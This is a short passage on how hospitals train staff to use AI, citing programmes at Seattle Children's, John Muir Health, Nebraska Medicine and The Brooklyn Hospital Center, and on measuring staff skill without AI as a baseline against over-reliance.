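Much of the practical work is training. Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling AI’s workforce readiness gap* gives three examples. Seattle Children's teaches all its staff what AI is and how to use it responsibly. John Muir Health in California trains people on each tool separately and is still designing a system-wide programme. Nebraska Medicine encourages staff to show one another how they use AI. Such training may well reduce misuse, but attendance records don't show how staff perform without AI. Outside research studies, the closest thing to a routine baseline is probably an existing quality programme, such as the one that tracks ADRs across the US Veterans Health Administration.

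The Brooklyn Hospital Center has a stricter rule that staff must be able to perform a task without AI before they may use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. A hospital that enforces such a rule by testing staff on a set of cases and keeping the scores has most of what it needs for a baseline. If a manager just assumes that qualified people have the skill, the hospital will have no earlier scores to compare with later performance.
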